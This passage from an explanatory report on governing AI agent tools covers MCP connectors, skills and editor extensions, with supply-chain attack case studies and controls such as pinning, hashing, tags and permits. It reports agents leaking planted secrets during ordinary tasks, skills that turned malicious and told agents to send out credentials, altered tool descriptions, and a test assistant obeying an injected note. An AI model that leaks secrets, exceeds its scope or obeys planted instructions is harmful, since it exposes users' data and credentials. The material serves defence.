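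Combinations of tools can do harm even when nobody attacks. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave agents 147 ordinary tasks with eight trusted MCP servers and placed fake passwords and keys in the files, databases and web pages that the agents would read. They checked whether the agents copied these secrets where they didn't belong. The main results exclude tasks that explicitly required copying everything. In the remaining tasks, such as writing a report or a script, agents copied secrets needlessly in 11.5% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 41.3% with MiniMax-M2.7, with three other models in between.

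Whether secrets spread depended more on the route the material took than on the model. With GPT-5.4, secrets spread in 74.4% of runs that moved material from a web browser to local files, though this rate includes some copying that the tasks required. Secrets never spread in tasks where the agent only came across them. The Rule of Two would have allowed most of these sessions, because they contained no text from an attacker. The researchers looked only for exact copies, so they would have missed any secret that an agent paraphrased or encoded.

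### Bounding authority instead

All four obstacles arise from trying to predict what a component will do, but limiting its authority requires no prediction. Suppose the invented company's order-lookup server runs under a database account that can only read orders. The database will reject any command from the server to delete an order, whether the command came from a careless line of code, a new model's interpretation of an instruction, a customer's delivery note or an interaction with another component. The company can also test the limit by using that account to try to delete an order, which is closer to an inspector's test of a crane than anything it can do with the server's code.

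An organisation can probably bound authority more reliably than capability, mainly because it chooses the limits, can write them down in full, and can have ordinary software enforce them. That software may also have flaws, but the same software serves many components, so effort spent checking it is more useful than effort spent checking each component.

Restricting the connector's access to the notes account would not have protected the price in the employee's mail, because the assistant already had access to the mail. The company must therefore limit what the whole host system can reach and send in one session. A party the company trusts must also enforce the limits, so the notes firm can't be the only one restricting its own use of transcripts.

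It can be hard to tell how tight a limit should be. Li and colleagues, who studied skills, observe that the skill format doesn't require a skill to state what it needs, so even when a host system confines a skill, neither the user nor an auditing tool can judge whether the confinement is adequate. A company can start with very little access and add more when a task fails, but this takes time and annoys the people trying to do the task.

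Even well-chosen limits on authority only cap the worst that can happen, and harm is still possible within them. The agents in *MCPHunt* leaked secrets using the same permissions they needed to read the source and write the result. Li, Sun and colleagues conclude that permissions on individual tools can't prevent this. In a small trial on one model and one kind of task, software that tracked the secrets and blocked them when the agent tried to write them reduced unsafe runs from 79.5% to 51.3%. A cut of about a third is useful, but it suggests that controlling the flow of information is harder than controlling access.

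### The cost to usefulness

Components are often useful because they have broad authority. Willison notes that access to private data is one of the most common purposes of tools. An assistant that can read mail, search notes and reply to a supplier saves more time than one that can do only two of these. Meta accepts that the Rule of Two will fit some popular uses badly, such as background processes where stopping for a person's approval would be disruptive.

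The history of ChatGPT plugins seems to offer only limited support for this objection, because plugins might have failed even with looser limits. Their manifests bound them to a declared set of operations, and few people used them. But Li and colleagues give other reasons for the failure as well. Writing a plugin required programming skill, and the format couldn't express a procedure with several steps.

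Some evidence also suggests that restrictions can have little effect on whether agents complete their tasks. In the trial that blocked secrets, agents completed 79.5% of tasks with the block and 76.9% without it. With only 39 runs in each condition, a moderate drop could have gone unnoticed, but a large one is unlikely. People often grant access to a whole account when the task needs a single folder. Removing the rest of that access doesn't hinder the current task, though it may hinder a later one.

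Without the comment tool, the invented employee has to copy the assistant's draft into the comment box herself, perhaps a few times a week. That is a small inconvenience for removing the easiest way for information to leave her mailbox. For a support team that answers hundreds of customers a day, however, approving every reply would either slow the work badly or lead staff to approve replies without thinking. The team would do better to keep the agent that reads customers' messages away from records it doesn't need, and to accept that some of its answers will still be wrong.

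## Components that change after approval

An approval covers only the version that the reviewer examined. The invented company approved its meeting-notes connector on 12 November 2026, but its reviewer had saved the tool definitions on 9 November. If the publisher changed something in those three days, the company approved a connector that nobody had examined. The risk grows after approval, because the employee always uses whatever the publisher's server offers that day.

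Five things can change after a component is approved: the code that users install, the tool descriptions, the program on the publisher's server, the content behind a link the component follows, and the component's owner. A check that detects one of these changes may miss the others.

### New code under a familiar name

For about 11 hours on October 29, 2026, users of the code editor Cursor could receive a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. Reuters' *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026) gives the period as about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. Cursor's figure of up to 5,000 users includes everyone who requested certain versions that day, and some of them may not have received the malicious copy.

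It took two weeks to establish how the attacker had published it. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* first reported that researchers had found the copy on Open VSX, a public marketplace from which Cursor takes extensions, and then added an update in which another researcher disputed this. Cursor published its own account on 13 November, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026). Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* sets out the steps:

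1. Cursor had issued an access key to Fireworks AI, a supplier that ran AI models for it, and Fireworks exposed the key.
2. The attacker used the key to copy records of coding sessions from storage that the two companies shared. Some of the records contained other credentials.
3. Those credentials gave the attacker access to several of Cursor's internal services, and to more data.
4. With a stolen internal credential, the attacker put altered copies of the extension into the marketplace's cache, the store of ready-made copies from which it serves downloads.

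Nobody had to submit a new version for review. The altered copies had Anthropic's genuine extension ID, and a user who checked the publisher's name would have found the right one. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, reports that the attack compromised neither Anthropic's own extension nor Open VSX. The report relies mostly on Cursor's account of its own failure, but Microsoft has separately stated that its marketplace never carried the malicious copies and that Anthropic's systems were not breached.

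The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension and tried to give the attacker lasting remote access. This failed on most Windows and Mac computers because one step needed administrator rights. Uninstalling the extension left the attacker's other files in place, so a company had to find and clean every machine that had received the malicious copy. An inventory that records versions makes that search much shorter.

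In August 2026 the security company Zenity described a slower attack on Skills.sh, a public skill registry owned by the cloud company Vercel. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, attackers copied existing skills under similar names and at first left the copies harmless. Once the copies had many installs, the attackers added instructions telling agents to collect passwords and access keys and send them out. A reviewer who tested one of these skills in its early weeks would have found that it worked, but checking the publisher might have shown that it was a copy.

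One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs. Zenity couldn't say how many people the attack harmed, and the install count is a poor estimate because it includes repeat installs and people who never updated from a harmless version. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills Zenity had identified, but anyone who had already installed one still has to delete it by hand.

### New descriptions and new programs on a server

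A remote connector's publisher can change a tool description without anyone installing anything. The invented publisher narrowed its search tool's description this way on 9 November, and could restore the old wording just as easily. In 2025 the security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack using a server that first offered a harmless description and later a malicious one. There seems to be no publicly confirmed attack of this kind on real users, but users would have trouble noticing one because few keep the old descriptions.

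The publisher can also change the server's program without changing the descriptions. Researchers knew of this problem before MCP existed, from Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. An Alexa skill is a voice application, unlike the agent skills discussed so far. Amazon holds the skill's list of spoken commands, but the skill's program can run on the developer's own server. In *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (2021), Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues studied about 90,000 Alexa skills. They also published a skill of their own and, after Amazon approved it, changed its program to ask users for more information. The change did not require a new approval. The experiment showed that a developer could do this, but an outsider could not tell how many of the 90,000 skills had changed in the same way.

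A program on the user's machine can depend on a server too. Pluto Security investigated three malicious editor extensions that fetched their instructions from a live server each time, so the extension files didn't contain them. The operator could change what all three did without publishing an update. Because the server's address stayed the same, Pluto's researchers could query it and trace the extensions to a known program for controlling other people's computers. A more careful operator could have sent the researchers harmless instructions.

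### New content behind a link, and new owners

Some skills tell the model to follow instructions on a web page, which can change while the skill's own files stay the same. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm AIR demonstrated the danger in June 2026 with a harmless skill that, by AIR's count, reached about 26,000 agents. A company can often avoid the problem by saving the page's text in the skill's folder and deleting the link. The saved text may go out of date, but the reviewer knows what it says.

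A component can change owners before any of its files change. The best-known case is The Great Suspender, a browser extension that its developer sold in 2020 and Google disabled as malware in early 2021. There is much less evidence for AI tools. In *Flawed extension scanning*, a bug report on Cursor's forum, a user describes moving from another editor to Cursor, which automatically installed his old extensions. Someone else had claimed one extension's name on Open VSX, and according to the user's analysis, the replacement sent data to an outside address. Nobody seems to have verified the report, and it concerns a name held by different owners on two marketplaces, not a sale.

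An attacker can also take over a component's updates without a change of owner. In 2025 the cloud security firm Wiz found that the publishers of over 100 extensions for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, had accidentally leaked the access tokens they used to publish updates. The Hacker News' *Over 100 VS Code Extensions Exposed Developers to Hidden Supply Chain Risks* (2025) reports that an attacker with these tokens could have sent malware to 150,000 installations. Microsoft revoked the tokens for its own marketplace. Many of the affected extensions were colour themes, which a reviewer might reasonably have put in the lightest tier.

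### How many harmful components start out harmless

Ox Security, a company that sells software security tools, published findings in November 2026 that favour checks at entry, whereas the cases above might suggest that a company should put most of its effort into watching for changes. Ox analysed 542,207 open-source components, including ordinary software packages, MCP servers and agent skills. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 67% ran on infrastructure that the publisher controls, so outsiders couldn't verify the code, and that 82% were malicious in the first version Ox observed.

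Neither percentage can refer to all 542,207 components. The 67% almost certainly describes MCP servers, because it follows a figure about them, but it could cover every server Ox examined or only those it flagged as suspicious. The 82% probably describes components that Ox had already judged harmful. It can't describe all MCP servers, because then most of them would be malicious. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't specify whether the harmful components were only MCP servers or also included packages and skills.

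Suppose that 82 of every 100 harmful components are harmful from the start, and that a company's entry check catches 90% of those.

stopped at entry = 82 × 0.90 ≈ 74

missed at entry = 82 − 74 = 8

harmful only later = 100 − 82 = 18

The entry check stops about three-quarters of the harmful components, more than any later check could, so a company that can run only one check should run this one. But 18 of the 26 that get through were harmless when the company examined them and became harmful only after a later change. As a company's entry check improves, such changes account for a larger share of its remaining risk.

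The 82% probably overestimates how many components were harmful from the start. Ox's analysis covered only July to October, and a component that was already malicious in July may have been harmless in the spring. Changes on publishers' servers are also the hardest to observe. The percentage also gives every component equal weight, although one that turns harmful after becoming popular can reach far more people than one that was malicious from its first day.

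### Pinning, step by step

Pinning means fixing a component to one exact version, usually by its cryptographic hash. Docker (2025), which makes software for running programs in isolated containers, uses it in its catalogue of MCP servers:

1. For each local server that it builds, Docker records the hash of one exact state of the publisher's source code. It doesn't rely on a label such as "latest", or even on a named release, because a publisher can later make either one point to different code.
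2. Docker's software rejects any catalogue entry in which this hash is missing or malformed.
3. Every night, a program looks for newer code from the publisher. If it finds some, it proposes moving the pin.
4. Two AI coding agents examine what has changed and rate the risk. A critical finding blocks the update, and high or medium findings produce a warning.
5. Docker's staff read the reports and decide whether to accept the new version.

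Docker gives the reviewing agents no secrets and no direct internet access, because the code they read might contain a prompt injection. By December 2025 the reviews had found programming errors with security implications but nothing malicious, so the agents haven't yet been tested by a real attack on the catalogue. Docker hopes to approve most updates automatically one day, which would make it more important to know whether the agents can catch an attack.

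Reviewing the changes between two versions is usually less work than reviewing a whole program. Docker mentions a fake package called postmark-mcp, in which a single line secretly copied outgoing emails to an attacker. A reviewer who could easily miss that line in a full program would have a good chance of spotting it in a short list of changes. But the list can be long. One of Docker's examples, an update to a toolkit from the payments company Stripe, combined 23 sets of changes.

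The company should pin the component's hash as well as its version number. In the Cursor attack, the intruder controlled what the cache delivered, so a computer that requested a version by number could have received the wrong file. A computer that also compared the file's hash with one from an earlier, clean copy would have rejected it. The pin must also cover the libraries the component uses, or the component may download new versions of them each time it starts.

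### Comparing the hashes of tool descriptions

The invented company can't pin the connector's program, which runs on the publisher's server, but it can fix the text that the assistant receives. The assistant's application, or a program placed in front of it, would do the following:

1. Fetch the list of tools through the employee's own account, because the server could send a reviewer's account different text.
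2. Put the tools and their fields in a fixed order, so that a harmless reshuffle doesn't change the hash.
3. Compute a hash of all the names, descriptions, schemas and annotations, and save the full text beside it.
4. Repeat this whenever the application fetches the list again. If the hash differs, withhold the new text from the model and send a reviewer both versions.

The comparison has to happen before the model receives the new text, because that text may contain the attack. The company needs the saved text as well as the hash, because the hash changes even when the publisher only corrects a comma. A reviewer who can see both versions can dismiss such a change in a few seconds.

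This method can't detect a change in the server's program. The company can repeat its tests, but each test detects only what the server does at that moment. If the server misbehaved for 11 hours, the same length of time that the tampered extension was available, a weekly test at a random time would have about a 7% chance of falling within that period (11 / 168). Some publishers let customers run the server software themselves, and the company could then pin it like any local component. Where a publisher doesn't, it is safer to assume that the program will change and to limit what the assistant sends to the server.

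### What should trigger a new review

Pinning and hash comparison leave several kinds of change uncovered:

| Change | Does a code pin stop it? | Does the hash of tool definitions change? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| New code that users install | Yes | Only if the definitions change too | Reading the differences between versions |
| New tool description | Yes, if the text is part of pinned code | Yes | Comparing the old and new text |
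| New program on the publisher's server | No | Only if the definitions change too | Repeated tests; limits on what the assistant sends |
| New content behind a link | No | No | A saved copy in place of the link |
| New owner | No, but the old code stays in use | No | Watching the domain, privacy policy and publishing account |

The invented company's review record already requires a new review if the component's hash changes or the assistant gains access to another system. The company should also require one if the component requests new permissions or gets a new owner, if the assistant gets a new model, or if an attack on the component or its publisher is publicly reported. A changed hash is the easiest of these triggers to automate. The expiry date still forces a review if every other trigger fails.

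The reviewer should do only the work each trigger requires. A reworded description takes a few minutes to read, and a new model requires rerunning the injection tests. If the connector gains a tool that can share recordings, or the notes firm is sold, the reviewer should treat the connector as a new component. If a company demands a full 16-hour review for every reworded sentence, its reviewers will soon approve changes without reading them.

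### Staged updates and late security fixes

In a staged update, a company waits before installing a new version, then gives it to a few users, and later to everyone. For example, the invented company could wait one day, update 10 of its 200 laptops, and update the other 190 two days later. The one-day wait would have avoided the tampered Claude Code extension, because Cursor withdrew it after 11 hours. Waiting helps only if somebody else discovers the problem in the meantime. Zenity's cloned skills show how long attackers may be willing to wait before making a malicious change, but the company's delay would have mattered only after that change.

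Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software* recommends six measures after the October attack, including control of updates. However, controlling updates can also delay security fixes. In 2025 Anthropic fixed a flaw in the Claude Code extension, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, that left users open to cross-site attacks, which come through a web page the user visits. According to Datadog Security Labs, Anthropic withdrew the vulnerable versions, and the extension was set to force an update that took effect after a restart. A company that had pinned the extension and blocked updates would have kept the flaw until someone changed the pinned version.

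Automatic updates therefore brought this extension's users an urgent repair one year and a backdoor the next. The Hacker News advises users to weigh the pros and cons of automatic updates. Waiting to update becomes more dangerous once a publisher announces a flaw, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find it. Pinning is worst for components that nobody maintains, such as the deprecated servers that coding agents install, because no newer version will come.

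A sensible compromise is to delay ordinary updates by a few days but exempt security fixes from the delay. An attacker could label a malicious update as a security fix, so the reviewer should first find the announcement on the publisher's own website, compare the file's hash if the publisher lists one, and read what has changed. This may take an hour for a small fix to a local server. If the reviewer can't finish within a day, the company can switch the component off until someone has checked the fix, provided its users can manage without it. The company can't choose when to update the remote meeting-notes connector, because the publisher's fixes and mistakes both reach the employee as soon as the publisher installs them.

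## Tags: what a label on a component says and does not enforce

A tag is attached to a component and gives information about its identity, review or behaviour. It can show the main findings of a review to the person or software about to use the component, but it can't stop them from using it. At the invented company, the employee who uses the meeting-notes connector will probably never open its review record. In the assistant's menu she sees a name, an icon and perhaps a badge.

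### Locks and tags on machines

American factories have worked with this limit for decades. A colleague might switch on a machine while a mechanic is reaching into it. *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, a US Occupational Safety and Health Administration rule (29 CFR 1910.147), covers two devices for preventing this. A lockout device, such as a padlock, physically holds the main switch off. A tagout device is a card fastened to the switch with a warning such as "Do Not Start", but anyone who ignores it can still start the machine.

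Under the rule, an employer must use a lock rather than a tag on any switch that can take one, unless the employer can show that tags and some extra measure, such as removing a valve handle, protect workers equally well. Since January 2, 1990, new machines have needed switches that accept a lock. Employers who use tags must teach workers that tags "may evoke a false sense of security".

Most tags on AI components, such as a checkmark or the words "read-only", are used to signal that people can go ahead, so a mistaken tag makes people less careful when they need to be. A factory tag, by contrast, is used to warn people off, so one left on by mistake mainly causes delay.

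### Who writes each tag and who checks it

| Claim | Example | Who writes it | Who checks it | What makes it false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Verified publisher | Platform | Platform, by confirming the publisher's identity or control of a domain | A stolen publishing key; a sale of the firm |
| Identity | Agent identifier or agent card | Whoever runs the agent | Often nobody, unless a trusted party signs it | A copied identifier; an exaggerated list of abilities |
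| Review level | Verified, Community or Custom | Platform | Platform, at the time of review | A change after the review |
| Behaviour | Read-only or destructive hint | Publisher | Some platforms; otherwise often nobody | A careless or dishonest publisher; a new program on the server |
| Contents and risks | Skill card | Registry or publisher | Scanners and a language model, on ClawHub | A wrong verdict; a risk that nobody disclosed |
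| Integrity | Cryptographic signature | Holder of the signing key | Software that installs the component | A stolen key |

Similar badges can mean different things. Docker marks each MCP server in its catalogue as coming from a "known publisher" or from the community, but it reviews the code in both cases, so the icon shows only who made the server. Anthropic's checkmark shows how closely Anthropic has reviewed a component. A company that accepts only "verified" components therefore needs to write down who must have verified them and what they must have checked.

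A known publisher isn't proof of accurate documentation either. *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to compare the documentation of 10,240 MCP servers with their code. In 13.6% of them, the documentation matched less than 80% of what the code does. The same was true of 14 of the 41 servers (34%) in the "Official" category. That group is small, and a large firm's server may have more functions than anyone has listed, but the "Official" label did not indicate the gap.

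### Identifiers for agents

For an attached agent, the publisher's name may not be enough, because one publisher can run thousands of copies for different customers. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, an identifier. Anyone dealing with that instance could then look up information such as a safety certification or whom to contact if it malfunctions. The paper compares this with aircraft, where an identifier picks out one particular Boeing 747 and also leads to information about the type.

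An identifier on the invented assistant's requests would let the notes firm tell them apart from the employee's own. If the assistant began posting hundreds of comments, the firm would also know whom to call, but the identifier wouldn't slow the comments down. An attacker's agent could omit the identifier, or copy someone else's if the firm couldn't check it. Identifiers therefore help most with legitimate agents that malfunction, unless services start rejecting agents without them.

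Agent cards are a similar idea already in use. They are part of Agent2Agent, an open protocol that Google contributed to the Linux Foundation. The protocol lets agents find and instruct one another. An agent's operator publishes a card with the agent's name, address, abilities and sign-in requirements. The operator can sign the card, which proves who wrote it but not that the agent is good at what the card lists.

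### What Anthropic's Verified label claims

Anthropic uses three labels for connectors. Verified means Anthropic has tested the connector's tools for quality and compatibility, and the connector met Anthropic's directory policy when reviewed. Community means Anthropic has screened the connector but not reviewed it in depth. Custom means the user added the connector and Anthropic hasn't reviewed it at all. The hypothetical employee's connector is Custom because she pastes in its address.

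Even the Verified label isn't a security audit and doesn't cover later changes. No label limits what a connector's tools can access. Claude shows a reminder before a user connects a Community connector, but once connected, its tools have the same capabilities and access as those of any other connector the user grants access to. If the notes firm's connector were listed as Community, the employee would click past one reminder, and the assistant could then search her notes just as it could with a Verified connector.

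The label does affect whether a connector can show its own embedded web pages inside Claude, which is a smaller matter. Anthropic enforces the tag for that feature and could presumably do the same for other features.

### Hints about what a tool does

In MCP, a tool's annotations consist mainly of short true-or-false hints from its publisher. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project described them in a post in March 2026, a year after it had introduced them. Three bear on safety:

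- `readOnlyHint` is true if the tool changes nothing. If the publisher leaves it out, applications should assume false.
- `destructiveHint` is true if a change may destroy something and not just add to it. The default is true.
- `openWorldHint` is true if the tool deals with an open-ended outside world, such as the web. The default is true.

The defaults are cautious, so an application should treat a tool without annotations as able to destroy things.

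The word "hint" was a compromise. During the design discussion, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how an application could use a flag that it couldn't trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, wanted applications to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The project kept the annotations, although a server labeled read-only can still delete files, and required applications to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

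OpenAI goes further, requiring publishers of plugins in its directory to set all three hints explicitly, and an automated review can flag values that look wrong. Even so, OpenAI tells publishers that annotations "do not grant permission". If they did, a publisher could extend its own permissions by changing one word. OpenAI also says annotations don't replace sign-in, checks on inputs or human confirmation of irreversible actions.

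The skill format has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues note that a skill can declare what it needs, but that the specification does not enforce the declaration. The old ChatGPT plugins did enforce this kind of declaration. Li and colleagues also describe a December 2025 demonstration in which researchers ran live ransomware through a skill. Once the user had approved the skill, it could read and write files, download code and open network connections without asking again.

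### Accurate hints on a risky tool

An honest publisher could label the invented connector like this:

| Tool | Read-only | Destructive | Open-world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search notes | True | False | False |
| Post comments | False | Depends on whose definition it uses | False |

OpenAI allows `openWorldHint` to be `false` for a tool confined to a private account, even if the service runs elsewhere. Choosing `destructiveHint` for the comment tool is harder. The MCP project contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, which suggests `false` because a comment only adds content. But OpenAI asks for `true` when a message can't be taken back, and doesn't accept an undo button alone as a reason for `false`. Two careful publishers could therefore label the same tool differently.

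The search tool's hints are accurate and have the most reassuring values available, yet this tool delivered the planted instruction in the company's own test. Each hint describes a single tool, so it doesn't capture the danger of combining tools. The MCP project accepts this point, and GitHub and OpenAI have drafted additional annotations for trust and sensitivity, which could help an application detect when a session holds both private data and text from outsiders.

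### How many tools carry hints

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the definitions of 98,291 tools in July 2026 from the remote servers in the official MCP registry that responded. Of these tools, 74.0% had at least one hint, counting a fourth hint on whether a call is safe to repeat. One publisher raised that share by supplying 45.0% of all the tools and setting every field on each of them. Without that publisher, 52.8% of tools had a hint.

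One combination of hint values appears on 39.9% of the tools, but on only 7.3% when the dominant publisher is excluded. Many hints may therefore come from a template rather than from a review of each tool. Only 3.1% of all tools are explicitly labeled as able to do something destructive. Trofimov and Novikov did not call any of the tools, so their census can't show whether the remaining publishers labeled their tools correctly.

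### Declared and actual behaviour

The nearest evidence on accuracy comes from studies of descriptions. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. For the 17,030 tools with descriptions, it used a language model to compare the description with the code. The model classified 1,907 as inconsistent, which is 11.2% of the described tools and 9.93% of all the tools. Such tools appeared in 35% of the servers.

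Most of these mismatches are more annoying than dangerous. The commonest kind, 35.4% of the total, was a description that promised features the code lacks. About a quarter of the mismatches, or just under 3% of the described tools, involved side effects that the description left out. Some individual cases were serious:

- A tool for converting PDF files "locally" uploaded them to an outside service.
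- A tool that supposedly just repeated a message also returned a secret key.
- A tool for placing orders on a financial exchange promised to ask for the user's explicit approval, but its code submitted the order directly.

The last description was effectively a tag for a safeguard that didn't exist. An employee who read it might well have turned off her own application's confirmation, thinking it redundant.

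The 11.2% is probably too low. The researchers checked 200 tools from each side of the model's verdict by hand. Of those it had judged inconsistent, 8 were fine, and of those it had judged consistent, 5 were not. Because the model passed far more tools than it flagged, the 5 errors matter more:

correctly flagged ≈ 1,907 × 192 / 200 ≈ 1,831

missed ≈ 15,123 × 5 / 200 ≈ 378

estimated share = (1,831 + 378) / 17,030 ≈ 13%

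By the same arithmetic, the model caught about 83% of the inconsistent tools, rather than the 97% that Shi and colleagues report for their evenly split sample. This correction is rough because it depends on only five cases.

Li, Ma and colleagues found a similar percentage, but they counted servers, not tools, and left out features that were promised but missing, so the agreement may be a coincidence. In one case that bears directly on the read-only hint, a server documented as a read-only link to GitHub contained a function that changes users' information. Carelessness probably explains most mismatches. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) counted 3,449 cases, across 10,831 servers, in which the explanation of an input didn't match the schema or the code, and attributed them to developers writing the code first and the description last.

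Neither Shi and colleagues nor Li, Ma and colleagues tested the hints. Hints may be more accurate than descriptions, because a true-or-false field may be easier to get right than a paragraph, or less accurate, because a publisher may copy them from another tool without thinking. A mismatch rate of around one in eight is a reasonable estimate for descriptions, but it is little more than a guess for hints until somebody runs a large sample of tools and checks their behavior against their hints.

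### Skill cards and signatures

Skill cards, such as those on ClawHub, describe a skill's contents and risks. The idea comes from model cards, which developers publish with AI models. According to Koc and colleagues, NVIDIA considers a skill verified only after it has been scanned, reviewed, signed and documented in a skill card. ClawHub produces the card and its verdict in the same automated step, so a mistake by the language model in that step can affect both. Readers can still use the card to see what access a skill needs, which a one-word verdict doesn't show.

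A signature supports a narrower claim with much stronger evidence. The signer hashes the file and transforms the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. If the check succeeds, the file has not changed since the key's holder signed it. Docker lets users run this check with one command on the servers it builds. The command also looks for the signature in a public log and prints which exact version of the source code went into the server.

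A harmful file can have a valid signature. The protection a signature gives also depends on who holds the key. In the October attack on Cursor's extension cache, the intruder had Cursor's credentials but not Anthropic's. A signature that only Anthropic could make would have exposed the altered copies if the editor checked it. A signature made by the marketplace would have helped only if the intruder couldn't reach the marketplace's key.

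Remote connectors mostly lack even a signature. *MCP-38* notes that servers deliver their tool definitions unsigned. The invented company's saved hash is a partial substitute because it reveals a change, but not who made it.

### A tag for the meeting-notes connector

The factory rule suggests how to design a tag. It requires each tag to identify the employee who applied it, and to hang where anyone about to operate the switch will see it at once. The invented company could put this one beside the connector's name in the assistant's menu:

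| Field | Invented tag |
|---|---|
| Component | Meeting-notes connector, search tool only |
| Version | Hash of the tool definitions received on 9 November 2026 |
| Reviewer | Named security engineer |
| Date | 12 November 2026 |
| Scope | Sales team, searching call notes from the company assistant |
| Known risk | Notes can contain outsiders' instructions; the assistant obeyed one in 3 of 20 test runs |
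| Not examined | The program on the publisher's server |
| Expiry | 31 January 2027, or earlier if the hash changes or the assistant gains access to another system |

The tag doesn't contain the word "safe", because the reviewer didn't establish that. The company should store the tag in its own system, where the notes firm can't edit it. The employee needs only the scope, the known risk and a contact name, so the menu could show those and display the rest on a click. Software can use the version and the expiry date, which an employee wouldn't check by hand.

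### False confidence, and software that reads the tag

Critics of labels worry that people who see a checkmark stop looking. The evidence that this happens with AI components is mostly indirect. The factory rule's warning reflects a regulator's judgment about machines. Tallyfy, a software firm, read more into a label than the platform claims when its guide treated acceptance into Anthropic's directory as verification. The MCP project also reports that most applications trust a server once the user has decided to install it, and make no further distinction. A false "read-only" label on a hastily installed server could therefore carry as much weight as a true one from the company's own developers.

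The best argument for tags is that software can act on them every time, whereas a person's attention may lapse. According to *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026), an unofficial guide to OpenAI's command-line agent Codex, the agent always asks for approval before it calls a tool marked destructive. An organisation could also write a rule that blocks tools tagged open-world in any session that has already read private data.

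*When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) points out that an annotation protects the user only if it makes the application stop and ask a person for confirmation. The server can also ask by sending a question through the application, but only if the application supports such questions. The specification doesn't settle what the server should do when the application doesn't support them. A "confirmed" field that the model fills in doesn't count as confirmation, because an injected instruction could tell the model to fill it in.

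Whether a false tag does harm depends on how the application uses it. An application that relies on a false "destructive" tag asks the user for one unnecessary click, but one that relies on a false "read-only" tag skips a confirmation that might have saved the user's files. A sensible rule is therefore to let any publisher's tags add a confirmation, but to let only tags from the organisation or someone it trusts remove one.

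Under that rule, an application would have to ask before calling at least 29% of the tools in the census. Publishers declared 3.1% of the tools potentially destructive, and another 26.0% had no annotations, so the cautious defaults class them as potentially destructive too. About nine in ten of the questions would therefore arise only because a publisher had left the fields empty. People who face that many questions tend to approve them unread, which brings back the false confidence. The organisation can avoid much of this by setting the hints itself during its review, which takes a few minutes per tool.

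Leaving the choice to users is less promising. GitHub offers a read-only mode for its MCP server, and the Model Context Protocol project reports that about 17% of users have switched it on. Some of the others need write access, but if each employee has to find the setting, many who could use read-only mode won't.

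## Permits: limiting what an approved component may reach

A permit allows people to use a component for a stated purpose, within limits, until the permit expires or the organisation withdraws it. The organisation sets the permit and software enforces it, so users don't make that choice.

A permit has seven parts. The invented company might fill them in like this after reviewing its meeting-notes connector:

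| Part | Invented entry | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Meeting-notes connector, search tool only, with the tool definitions received on 9 November 2026 | List of permitted connectors; comparison of hashes |
| Purpose | Finding out what people said on the user's own sales calls | Nothing directly |
| Scope | Reading the user's own notes account | Access token that permits reading only |
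| Duration | 12 November 2026 to 31 January 2027; each token lasts one hour | Expiry dates in the software |
| Issuer | Named security engineer | Only administrators can edit the list |
| Conditions | Sales team only; no search once the session has opened mail or files | Gateway that checks every call |
| Revocation | Any security engineer on duty removes the connector from the list and cancels its tokens | The same list; the notes service |

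No program can check the purpose directly, because a search for the supplier's name looks the same whether the employee wanted it or a planted instruction caused it. The scope and conditions are meant to rule out most uses that don't fit the purpose. The condition about mail addresses a risk the review left open, that the assistant could copy a line from an email into a search. But it also means that an employee who has just asked about an email must start a new session before she can search her notes.

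### What failed on Piper Alpha

Heavy industry has long used permits for dangerous jobs such as welding near fuel or cutting into a pipe. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains in *Why are permit to work systems important?* that a permit to work states exactly what work people will do and when, and which parts of the plant are safe. Workers sign it to show that they understand the risks. HSE warns that issuing a permit doesn't by itself make a job safe.

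On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. A public inquiry led by Lord Cullen examined the disaster, and the government published his report in November 1990, as Hansard (1990) records. Little physical evidence survived, so the inquiry could establish only the most likely sequence. Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005) summarises it:

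1. Staff had issued two permits for one pump. One covered a repair to the pump, and the other covered work on its relief valve, which releases excess pressure. Workers had removed the valve and loosely fitted a blank plate in its place.
2. The valve work wasn't finished by the end of the shift. The supervisor suspended that permit and returned it to the control room without telling the operating staff.
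3. At the shift handover, nobody mentioned the valve. The logs didn't mention it either.
4. Later that evening the other pump failed. The control room staff knew only about the repair permit, so they had the first pump restarted. Fuel leaked at the plate and caught fire.

Neither permit mentioned the other, and staff had probably filed them in different places. According to the Loss Prevention Bulletin, nobody had tested the plate for leaks.

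The inquiry found that such lapses were routine. Workers often left out signatures and gas test results, and the people who closed permits often hadn't inspected the site. Management didn't check the system independently. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported Cullen's criticism that the operator assumed all was well because it hadn't heard of any problems. Yet a senior technician had raised concerns about the permits in the year of the disaster, and the company had already pleaded guilty in a case over a worker's death that a permit failure had helped cause.

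Software can enforce a permit by blocking a call, whereas a paper permit can't stop anyone from starting a pump. But two of the failures could easily recur at the invented company. Suppose one engineer permits the notes connector and another permits a connector that posts to the web. Each permit may be sensible on its own, but together they give an attacker a way to get data out. Each permit should therefore list the others for the same assistant, and the issuer should read them together.

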